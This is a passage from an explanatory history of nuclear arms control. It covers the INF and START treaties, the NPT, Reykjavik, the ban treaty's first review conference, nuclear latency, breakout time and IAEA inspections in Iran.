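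The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. American missiles of this type in West Germany could have reached the western Soviet Union in around ten minutes, which left Soviet leaders very little time to check a warning. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

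Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed under the INF Treaty. In May 1991, at a Soviet test range, the American and Soviet team leaders jointly signed the report on the last of 654 SS-20s, the main Soviet missile the treaty covered (the scene is on the cover of Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). Allowing inspectors in was a large change for Moscow, since Stalin would not allow foreigners near his uranium mines in 1946. The treaty, which lasted until 2019, required both countries to destroy the missiles but let them keep the warheads' nuclear material.

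START I, signed in July 1991, cut the long-range forces that SALT had only capped. Each side could keep up to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Both met the limits by the end of 2001. Two months after the signing, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from most overseas bases, and would take its bombers off alert. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. These presidential initiatives affected thousands of weapons and needed no negotiation, but no inspectors checked them, so neither side could be sure what the other had done.

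It is hard to say how much START and the initiatives reduced the risk, because the Cold War was ending anyway. Better relations made the cuts possible and would have made war less likely even without them. The case that the INF Treaty reduced the risk is stronger, because it removed weapons that shortened warning times while the two blocs still faced each other in Germany.

### More nuclear-armed states

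In 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. The nine countries that now have nuclear weapons form 36 possible pairs of opponents, while 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but each new arsenal would still need its own locks, warning systems and trustworthy officers.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was an early, modest obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and most other countries joined them. Underground tests remained legal because the three could not agree on inspections to detect them. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, and required new nuclear states that joined it to test underground, which was more difficult. It did not stop the arms race,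 and the United States carried out most of its tests after 1963. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere. India joined, and tested its first device underground in 1974.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anybody or help other countries make them. All other members agree to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and get a promise about disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

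The disarmament promise is in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. It also mentions a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional forces as well. Article VI sets no deadline and no penalty. Countries without nuclear weapons complain that they have kept a precise promise in exchange for a vague one. The nuclear powers can point to deep cuts since 1986, but they have never negotiated together on eliminating their weapons.

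*Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI* records that the NPT has 191 members and that they extended it indefinitely in 1995. Only four countries have built lasting arsenals since China's first test in 1964, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is only part of the reason. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Many other members did not want one. The treaty probably helped most by reassuring the remaining countries, which could forgo a bomb as long as inspectors reported that their neighbours were forgoing one too.

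Waltz would have disagreed that this made the world safer. He argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might reduce war, because new owners would become as cautious as the old ones. But new owners have also had to learn to prevent accidents and avoid misreading warnings, and the United States took more than thirty years to become tolerably good at preventing accidents.

### Loose weapons and material

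When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it had around 30,000 nuclear warheads, including more than 3,000 long-range ones in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Guards and scientists were going unpaid, and the theft or sale of a weapon was a greater danger than a planned attack by a government. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to 400 million dollars in the first year on helping the former enemy secure and dismantle its weapons.

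The Nunn–Lugar programme paid for secure railway cars, better fences and accounting, and for cutting up missiles and submarines. By the end of 1996, all the warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had gone to Russia. Over two decades, the programme helped take more than 7,600 long-range warheads out of service. In a related operation in 1994, American teams flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two dozen bombs, out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan.

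The programme addressed a real risk of theft. In December 1994, police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from smugglers. Nobody has exploded a stolen weapon or a bomb made from stolen material, but we can't tell how many thefts the programme prevented.

### Why measures followed frights, and why forces resisted them

Governments usually needed a scare before they adopted an idea they already had. Diplomats had discussed a hotline before the Cuban crisis, defence officials wanted to ground the nuclear-armed bombers before Thule, and Nunn and Warner proposed their centres before the scares of autumn 1983. Each proposal had definite drawbacks, while its benefit, a war avoided, was impossible to see. A near-disaster made that benefit easy to imagine and gave leaders on both sides a reason to act that didn't depend on trusting each other.

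Many of the drawbacks fell on the armed forces. American nuclear planners speak of an "always/never" rule, under which a weapon must always work when the president orders it and never go off otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it can also keep a weapon from working when ordered if the code fails to arrive. The Joint Chiefs opposed locks in Europe on these grounds, arguing that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. The objection was reasonable, because an enemy who thought the codes might not get through would have less to fear from retaliation.

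Military resistance weakened when a measure gave the forces something they wanted. Locks on nuclear weapons let commanders keep control of them while spreading them out in a crisis to make them harder to destroy. The navies accepted rules at sea partly because their own crews were at risk.

### A worked illustration

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose five separate routes to nuclear use have these annual risks, and a new measure halves the risk from misread warnings.

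| Route | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or unauthorised use | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Misread warning or crisis | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Deliberate first strike | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| War between newer nuclear states | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Stolen weapon or material | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total, approximately | 1.0% | 0.8% |

If the routes are independent, the exact yearly total is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding each. With chances this small, adding the risks gives nearly the same result. Misread warnings made up 40 percent of the total, so halving that risk cuts the total by a fifth and lowers the cumulative risk over 50 years from about 39 percent to 33 percent. Halving the accident risk instead would have lowered it only to about 38 percent.

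In practice the routes affect one another. A crisis makes both accidents and misread warnings more likely, so a measure that prevents crises lowers several risks at once. A measure can also lower one risk while raising another. Airborne alert, for example, made a first strike less attractive but caused crashes. If taking missiles off alert halved the risk from misread warnings but doubled the risk of a deliberate first strike, from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, the total would be back at 1 percent.

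## Abolishing the weapons: from Reykjavik to the ban treaty

The hotline, the locks and the treaties lowered the annual risk of nuclear war, but some risk remains as long as the weapons do. Abolitionists base their case on that remaining risk. In November 1995 the Australian government asked seventeen experts to plan a route to a world without nuclear weapons. Two of them, Robert McNamara and General Lee Butler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, knew deterrence from experience. The Canberra Commission (1996) concluded that the idea that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them "defies credibility".

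The arithmetic supports this if the annual risk stays above some minimum. At a constant 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk passes 50 percent after 69 years, and at 0.1 percent it does so after 693 years. The argument fails if the annual risk keeps shrinking towards zero. If it started at 1 percent and halved every decade, the cumulative risk would never exceed about 18 percent. Abolitionists therefore need a reason to expect the risk to stop falling, and the Commission gave several: warning and command systems are complicated, a government that owns the weapons can lose control of its country, and more states may acquire them.

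The Commission's other arguments are weaker. It thought the only military use left for nuclear weapons was to deter other nuclear weapons, so nobody would need them if nobody had them. Waltz would not have accepted this, because he thought they also prevented conventional war between the great powers. The Commission replied that nuclear weapons had not prevented wars involving the major powers. That is true of Vietnam and Afghanistan, but Waltz's claim was about the great powers fighting each other. The Commission also thought that as long as a few states had nuclear weapons, others would be tempted to get them. India did follow China, and Pakistan followed India, but most countries have chosen not to.

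The Commission's endpoint was the elimination of every weapon and an assurance that nobody would make them again. Diplomats have put nearly all their effort into elimination.

### Reykjavik, October 1986

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came closer to agreeing to eliminate nuclear weapons than any other leaders of nuclear powers. Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting in a letter of 15 September 1986, and they met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a collection of declassified documents from both sides, shows that American officials misjudged what was coming. George Shultz, the secretary of state, told Reagan to expect little more than preparation for a later summit. Gorbachev had told his team that the ultimate goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons, following a Soviet programme of January 1986 that set 2000 as the target date.

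On the first morning, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Gorbachev offered to halve both sides' strategic weapons and eliminate their longer-range intermediate missiles in Europe. In return, both countries would stay in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years and keep any work on space-based defences inside laboratories. That condition would have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences.

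By the last afternoon each side had a written ten-year plan. The texts, in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986), have much in common.

| | Soviet proposal | Final American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate the remaining strategic arms, including bombers | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
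| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| Testing of space-based defences | Only in laboratories | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits |
| After ten years | Negotiate what comes next | Either side may deploy defences |

The American version would have left bombers and cruise missiles, in which the United States was strong, so Gorbachev asked why the second stage covered less than the first. As they discussed this, Reagan said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. In the American record, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev answered that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Gorbachev sounds more guarded in the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), where he replies, "We could say that, list all those weapons."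 In both records, Reagan suggests that negotiators in Geneva draft the treaty, and Gorbachev agrees.

Gorbachev then returned to his demand that SDI testing be confined to laboratories. Reagan said that researchers eventually have to test what they have built outdoors, and that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI. He wanted defences, which he compared to gas masks, as insurance in case the Soviet Union rebuilt its missiles or a "madman" somewhere made new ones. Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would think him a fool if he agreed to destroy Soviet missiles while the United States tested a system for stopping them.

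Gorbachev's worry was reasonable, because a missile defence that hardly matters against thousands of warheads might stop every one once the other side has only a few hundred left. Reagan replied that there would be no missiles left to stop by the time anyone could deploy defences. That was true only if both sides finished the plan. If it broke down in the eighth year, the country with the better-tested defence would have a large advantage. As with the Baruch Plan, one side feared the very thing the other wanted as insurance against cheating. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, had told the Americans during overnight talks that their terms required "an exceptional level of trust".

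Neither leader gave way, and the meeting ended without an agreement. Gorbachev softened his position afterwards. On 30 October the Soviet leadership discussed allowing tests in the air and at ground sites, though still not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton write that he had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula, which seems a little generous given that exception.

The US government was moving the other way. The State Department told its Geneva negotiators to avoid discussing the specifics of Reagan's proposals. Ikle's *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy* (1986) includes a message in the name of Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger that urges rejecting any new limit on SDI research, partly because nobody could verify that the Soviet Union was obeying it. In November, Reagan signed a directive that kept the aim of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out the talk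 of eliminating all nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs objected even to the smaller aim, saying they would need much more money for conventional forces.

At Reykjavik, the two leaders were close to a framework for cutting missiles but a long way from abolition, though people often describe the summit as a deal on abolition that failed over one word. They spent only a few sentences on abolition, had no plan for inspecting warheads, and had not consulted Britain, France or China, which had weapons of their own. The experts' overnight talks did produce the ceilings that START I later adopted, and the offer on intermediate-range missiles led to the INF Treaty.

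### From the World Court to Prague

Ten years later abolitionists turned to international law. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever legal. According to the Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), threat or use would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but the Court could not decide about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this point, and the president's casting vote settled it. The exception is large because governments say they keep nuclear weapons for exactly that circumstance.

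The judges unanimously held that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. This goes further than the wording of the NPT's Article VI, which requires states only to pursue negotiations. But advisory opinions are not binding, and no nuclear power changed its policy because of this one.

The Canberra Commission reported five weeks later. It wanted the five recognised nuclear powers to commit themselves "unequivocally" to elimination, and then take their forces off alert, store warheads away from missiles, stop testing and promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It decided against setting a deadline for eliminating the last weapon, partly because states might need a long time to gain confidence in inspections. The Commission accepted that no inspection system gives certainty, so governments would have to judge how much assurance was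 enough.

The Australian government that had set up the Commission lost an election before the report came out, and its successor did little with the report. The United States and Russia still negotiated further cuts, and the five powers went decades without a nuclear test explosion. *Thirty years on* (2026), by IPPNW, an international federation of physicians against nuclear war, is therefore too harsh when it states that none of the recommendations have been implemented.

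At the 2000 NPT review conference, all five nuclear-weapon states made the commitment, giving an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The Commission had predicted that such a promise would instantly change war planning and the need for new weapons. It changed neither, which is a reason to doubt how much declarations of intent can do.

In January 2007 the idea gained support from people who had spent their careers managing deterrence. Shultz, the former defence secretary William Perry, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the former senator Sam Nunn called for a world without nuclear weapons in the *Wall Street Journal*. *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* argued that deterrence had been essential during the Cold War but was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". Terrorists might get a bomb and would be hard to deter. New nuclear states also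 lacked the safeguards that Washington and Moscow had built over decades, partly by learning from mistakes that happened not to be fatal.

Most of the steps Shultz and his colleagues proposed were arms control measures: longer warning times, smaller arsenals, better-guarded nuclear material and an end to producing fissile material for weapons. They argued that governments also needed the goal of abolition, because other countries would otherwise think the steps unfair, though nobody would believe in the goal unless the steps were taken. The argument is sensible, but it makes abolition partly a means to better management. In January 2010 they published another article in the same newspaper, titled "How to Protect our Nuclear Deterrent".

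President Obama adopted both halves of this position. Obama (2009), in *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, committed the United States to seek a world without nuclear weapons, though he said this might not be achieved in his lifetime. He added that the country would keep an effective arsenal "as long as these weapons exist". Nearly every nuclear power could make the same promise, and if they all kept it, none would disarm completely, because each would be waiting for the others to finish. Breaking this deadlock would take a schedule under which they all reach zero together.

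The speech led to the New START treaty and a series of summits on securing nuclear material. Obama also promised to pursue American ratification of the treaty banning all nuclear tests and a new treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons, but he got neither. To win Senate votes for New START, his administration promised heavy spending on the nuclear weapons complex.

### States that gave up nuclear weapons

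Four countries have given up nuclear weapons on their territory, and the cases are less alike than they sound.

South Africa secretly built six bombs and started a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after he took office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and keeping the bombs had made it harder to end the country's isolation. Some historians think the white government also did not want to hand them to its successor. In 1993, two years after joining the NPT, South Africa admitted that it had built the bombs. IAEA inspectors then compared production records with the uranium on hand and found no sign that any was missing.

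South Africa's case proves that a state can dismantle its own arsenal and satisfy inspectors afterwards. But the government had already concluded that it no longer needed the weapons, and it cooperated fully with the inspectors, who had to account for only six bombs' worth of uranium. South Africa also kept the uranium, under safeguards.

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine had the most, with roughly 1,900 strategic warheads, but it couldn't launch them because Moscow held the codes. Ukraine might have bypassed the locks in time, but it would also have had to maintain the warheads without the Russian plants that made them, against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington. In return for sending the warheads to Russia, it received money, reactor fuel and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. The United States, Britain and Russia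 promised in the memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders, but did not commit to defending them.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Many people concluded that Ukraine would have been safe if it had kept the warheads. That is possible, though it assumes Ukraine could have turned them into a working second-strike force before Russia stopped it. Whether or not that assumption is right, the example damages disarmament, because any government asked to give up nuclear weapons in exchange for promises will now think of Ukraine.

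The Soviet Union conducted more than 450 nuclear tests in Kazakhstan, which has since become one of the most active campaigners for abolition. Belarus, by contrast, dropped its constitutional aim of being free of nuclear weapons in 2022, and Russia says it has stationed weapons there since 2023.

None of the four gave up an arsenal that it controlled and still thought it needed. All nine of today's nuclear powers would have to do that.

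### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

By 2010 many governments had stopped expecting the nuclear powers to lead. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people and whether anybody could help the survivors. In December 2026 the physicians' group IPPNW made the same case to the treaty's members, telling them that the Hiroshima bomb destroyed 42 of the city's 45 hospitals and that no health system could respond meaningfully to even one explosion (IPPNW 2026). Defenders of deterrence can accept all of this, since they think the threat deters because its results would be so terrible. But the conferences gave countries without nuclear weapons a reason to act on their own, because fallout and famine would reach them too.

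On 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, which has American bombs on its soil, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. Members may not develop, test, make, acquire, possess, stockpile or use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them. They may not let another country station such weapons on their territory, or help anyone do what the treaty forbids. They must also help victims of nuclear use and testing. The ban on threats rules out deterrence, and the ban on help makes it hard for a country to join while relying on an ally's nuclear protection.

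A state with nuclear weapons can join the ban treaty in two ways. It can destroy its weapons first and then let an international authority verify that none are left, or it can join first, take its weapons out of operation at once, and destroy them under a binding plan with deadlines. In 2022 the members set a limit of ten years for this, extendable by up to five. A country that hosts another country's weapons has 90 days to remove them. Leaving the treaty takes twelve months' notice, compared with three for the NPT. A member that is at war when the notice runs out has to stay until the war ends.

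At the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 more signatories that had not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), a UN News report. Together they are a majority of the world's countries. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them.

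### The first review conference

The ban treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Earlier that year, the NPT's review conference had ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the ban treaty conference, opened by repeating, almost word for word, the Canberra Commission's sentence about keeping the weapons in perpetuity. Melissa Parke, who directs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), rejected the idea of managing the danger, saying "There is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability."

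The conference closed with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as reported in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The declaration called on all other countries to join the treaty and expressed alarm that states were relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals.

The members adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The members easily agreed on deterrence because they don't practise it, but they could not yet agree on a fund that would have cost them money. The countries most responsible for the damage, which might be expected to pay, are outside the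 treaty.

### Can a ban come before disarmament?

Critics object that a ban without the nuclear powers has not removed a single warhead. They also say that the treaty leaves the hardest practical work, verification, undone. It requires an international authority to verify disarmament but does not name one, and it does not explain how inspectors would confirm that a warhead is real without learning how to build one. Small errors in verification would matter a great deal, because one percent of the world's separated plutonium would be enough for about 700 bombs.

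Supporters answer that the details depend on which state joins and what it owns, so negotiators can settle them when the time comes. *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them; Kawasaki, 2026), a Japanese campaigner's account of the conference, also reports that the members have made progress on verification. But no nuclear power would commit to a plan until it knew how inspectors would check its rivals, so this work has to come early to persuade anyone.

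Campaigners answer the larger objection by arguing that stigma comes before elimination. They point to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the legal trade in mines nearly ended, and the United States almost stopped using them. Campaigners argue that a ban changes what counts as respectable, so banks stop lending to manufacturers, allies ask awkward questions, and the weapons eventually become more trouble to their owners than they are worth.

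The comparison with landmines has become less encouraging. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. These democracies had accepted the stigma against mines but quickly set it aside, so a stigma against nuclear weapons would probably not outweigh a similar fear. Armies can also replace mines with other weapons, while nuclear powers believe that nuclear weapons have no substitute. Chemical weapons may be a better model for elimination. Countries had condemned their use since 1925, but the large stockpiles were destroyed only after the United States and Russia joined a treaty with detailed inspections in the 1990s.

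Stigma also puts more pressure on democracies than on other nuclear states, because campaigners can lobby a parliament in London or Paris but not in Pyongyang. If public pressure disarmed only the democracies, the result would be closer to the monopoly Brodie feared than to abolition.

### What would show that the ban works

Continued modernisation of nuclear arsenals is only weak evidence against the treaty, because even its supporters expected the nuclear powers to resist at first. The nuclear powers' hostility to the treaty counts slightly in its favour. In 2020 the United States wrote to countries that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw, which suggests that officials thought it might harm American policy.

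The most promising sign so far came in November 2022, when the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear powers, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The ban treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier, and campaigners claim some of the credit for the declaration. But Russia had been making such threats over Ukraine all year, which gave other governments reason enough to object without the treaty. Russia also signed the declaration, but it continued to make nuclear threats afterwards.

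A change that the security situation does not explain would be better evidence. Several European countries host American nuclear bombs, and each has a parliament and an active disarmament campaign. If one of them sent the bombs home and joined the treaty while its relations with Russia were still bad, the ban would be the most likely reason. Among the nuclear powers themselves, the clearest proof would be internal papers showing that a government dropped a weapon or a threat because the treaty had made it politically damaging. Those papers usually stay secret for decades, so budgets are the best early guide. A nuclear power that cancelled a new missile it could afford, without a matching cut by its rivals, would be doing something that deterrence theory does not predict.

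## Whether a disarmed world could stay disarmed: nuclear latency and breakout time

If the nuclear powers joined the ban treaty and dismantled every warhead, the knowledge and much of the fissile material would remain, so a government that changed its mind could rearm. Whether abolition would end the danger or leave another one to manage depends on how long rearming would take and whether other countries would notice in time to respond.

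Many countries without nuclear weapons could already build them, and their history is the best evidence we have.

### States that could build the bomb

A country has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but hasn't. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, counts a country as latent if it has enriched uranium or separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, because making fissile material is the hardest part of building a bomb. A country that has only power reactors doesn't count. A partially latent state has done this enrichment or separation only on a laboratory scale and can make far too little material for a bomb. A fully latent state has a pilot or commercial plant that could make enough for at least one.

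Fuhrmann, a political scientist, worked with nuclear engineers for several years and found about 250 such sites in 33 countries. According to Lodgaard, who reviewed the book, thirteen of those countries reached partial latency, ten reached full latency and ten built weapons. In almost every year from 1939 to 2012, latent states outnumbered armed ones. Fuhrmann admits the list may miss some plants, especially recent ones.

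Countries take a long time to become latent. The book's theory chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, reports that eighteen countries have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges and only seven have succeeded. Those seven took fifteen years on average to build a large plant, and Iran took twenty-one. If abolition also closed the world's enrichment and plutonium plants, a newcomer would need a long time to build a bomb, but today's nuclear powers would need much less time because they have people who have done it before.

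### Whether latency deters

A latent state can try to deter its enemies by threatening to build a bomb if provoked, by threatening to build and use one during a war, or by letting them wonder whether it already has one. All of these threats are weaker than a real arsenal because the punishment comes late. An attacker may expect to win the war, or destroy the nuclear plants, before a bomb is ready. Fuhrmann points out that Germany and the Soviet Union took little more than a month to conquer Poland in 1939.

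Fuhrmann thinks latency deters best under three conditions. The state must be able to make fissile material, and its rivals must know it. The stakes must be high, because nobody would believe that Japan would build a bomb over a brief intrusion by Russian aircraft. The state must also convince its rivals that it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. If they expect it to build a bomb anyway, they have less reason to hold back and more reason to attack soon. He calls a programme restrained if the state's leaders have not committed themselves to building a bomb.

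One of his tests uses pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010. He measured how similarly the two voted at the United Nations, a standard indicator of how far their foreign policies agree, and looked at what changed after one of them became latent. Votes can converge for other reasons, so he compared these pairs with similar ones:

estimated effect = change in pairs where one state became latent − change in similar pairs where neither did

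When the new latent state had a restrained programme, the two rivals' policies became 8 to 12 percent more alike, and the effect lasted at least six years. When the state was racing for a bomb, their policies became 10 to 32 percent less alike. Fuhrmann also found that latent states with restrained programmes had fewer international crises, and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. States that were racing for a bomb deterred conflict less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

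This is useful evidence, but UN votes are very different from decisions about war. The comparison also can't rule out that improving relations caused some of the restraint, since a government that expects to get on better with its rival has less reason to want a bomb. Fuhrmann regards the statistics as secondary to his twenty case studies. The statistics record what a state was doing, while deterrence depends on what its rivals thought it was doing.

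Fuhrmann (2026) returned to the argument in August with *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, where he keeps the three conditions and still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to meet them. All three are American allies, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety comes from latency and how much from American protection.

### What breakout time measures

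Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon after deciding to do so. For a country that enriches uranium, it depends on how much uranium the country has in stock, how enriched that uranium already is, and how fast its plants can work. Roughly,

breakout time = enrichment work still to do / work the plants can do each month

Suppose, in invented units, that producing a weapon's worth of material from natural uranium takes 100 units of work, and a country's plants can do 10 units a month. Breakout then takes ten months. If the country already has enough partly enriched uranium to save 80 units, breakout takes two months, and doubling the plants' capacity cuts that to one.

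Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning, so uranium enriched to 60 percent has already had nearly all the work that weapons-grade uranium needs. The size of the stock also affects breakout time, because a country with too little partly enriched uranium for a whole weapon has to make up the difference by enriching uranium from a lower level.

Breakout time doesn't include the time needed to build a weapon. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in less than two weeks, but would need several more months to produce a weapon. A warhead that fits on a missile generally takes longer to build than a crude device. A country would therefore need longer than its breakout time before it could launch a nuclear attack. Officials still use the measure because enrichment plants are fairly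 easy to watch, while the later work can take place in almost any secure building.

### How safeguards turn breakout time into warning

IAEA safeguards start from each country's declaration of its nuclear material, which inspectors compare with their own measurements. The inspectors put seals and cameras at storage sites and plants so they can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits, and they take dust samples that can reveal undeclared enrichment.

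Inspectors have no power to stop a government from breaking out, but they can tell other governments that it has started:

warning time = breakout time − time taken to detect it

If breakout takes a year and inspectors notice after a month, other governments have eleven months to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare an attack. They may get no warning if breakout takes two weeks and inspectors come once a month. The IAEA therefore aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within about a month, and allows about a year for low-enriched uranium.

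Secret plants are a harder problem, and hidden AI capability would pose the same one. Checking the accounts of a declared plant doesn't reveal whether a state has undeclared ones. Before 1991, Iraq did some of its secret weapons work at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It improves the odds of finding a secret plant, but only in countries that accept it and comply with it.

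### Iran: inspection, then force

Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal lengthened it to about a year by limiting the three things breakout time depends on. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than about 300 kilograms of it, and run no more than about 5,000 older centrifuges. Iran also accepted closer inspection than any other country did. In exchange, other governments lifted sanctions.

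The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022, which left inspectors with fewer ways to detect a breakout. Over the same period, its breakout time shrank. It started enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, and in February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout would take about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018.

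Some Iranian leaders expected this position to protect them. In 2005 the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that attacking Iran would be "foolhardy" once it had mastered the production of nuclear fuel. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (April 2025), Fuhrmann judged Iran technically well placed to deter an attack. He added that preventive strikes were more likely because some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb.

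Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran was then enriching uranium on a large scale and had a great deal at stake, but its enemies did not believe in its restraint. The attack therefore fits Fuhrmann's theory, and the case is stronger because he had identified this weak point two months earlier. The attack fits less well with his suggestion that Iran might still deter an attack by being able to hide its centrifuges and uranium, since Iran may have had that ability and was attacked anyway.

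According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, what condition it was in, or whether it contained nuclear material.

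The agency could not account for the uranium either. It had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the bombing started, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, but inspectors did not return to the bombed sites as a result. In March the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he believed a significant amount of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. No inspector has been able to check this.

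Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information on its programme, and asked the IAEA to protect the confidentiality of its work. Iran may be using these worries as an excuse, but they have some basis, because an air force could use an inspector's report on where the uranium is to choose its targets. Stalin had a similar reason for keeping surveyors away from his mines in 1946.

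Force has probably left Iran able to enrich far less uranium than it could in May 2025, and rebuilding its plants could take years. But outsiders can no longer estimate its breakout time with any confidence, because they don't know how much usable uranium it has or whether the Isfahan plant works. Inspectors had provided that information, but inspection left Iran able to enrich. It also depended on Iran's consent, and Iran kept to the 2015 limits for only about a year after the United States withdrew from the deal.

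### Iraq after Osirak, and Japan

Israel had tried to stop a nuclear programme by force before. In June 1981 it bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have made several Hiroshima-type bombs. Israel needed to hit only one site to stop Iraq from making plutonium there.

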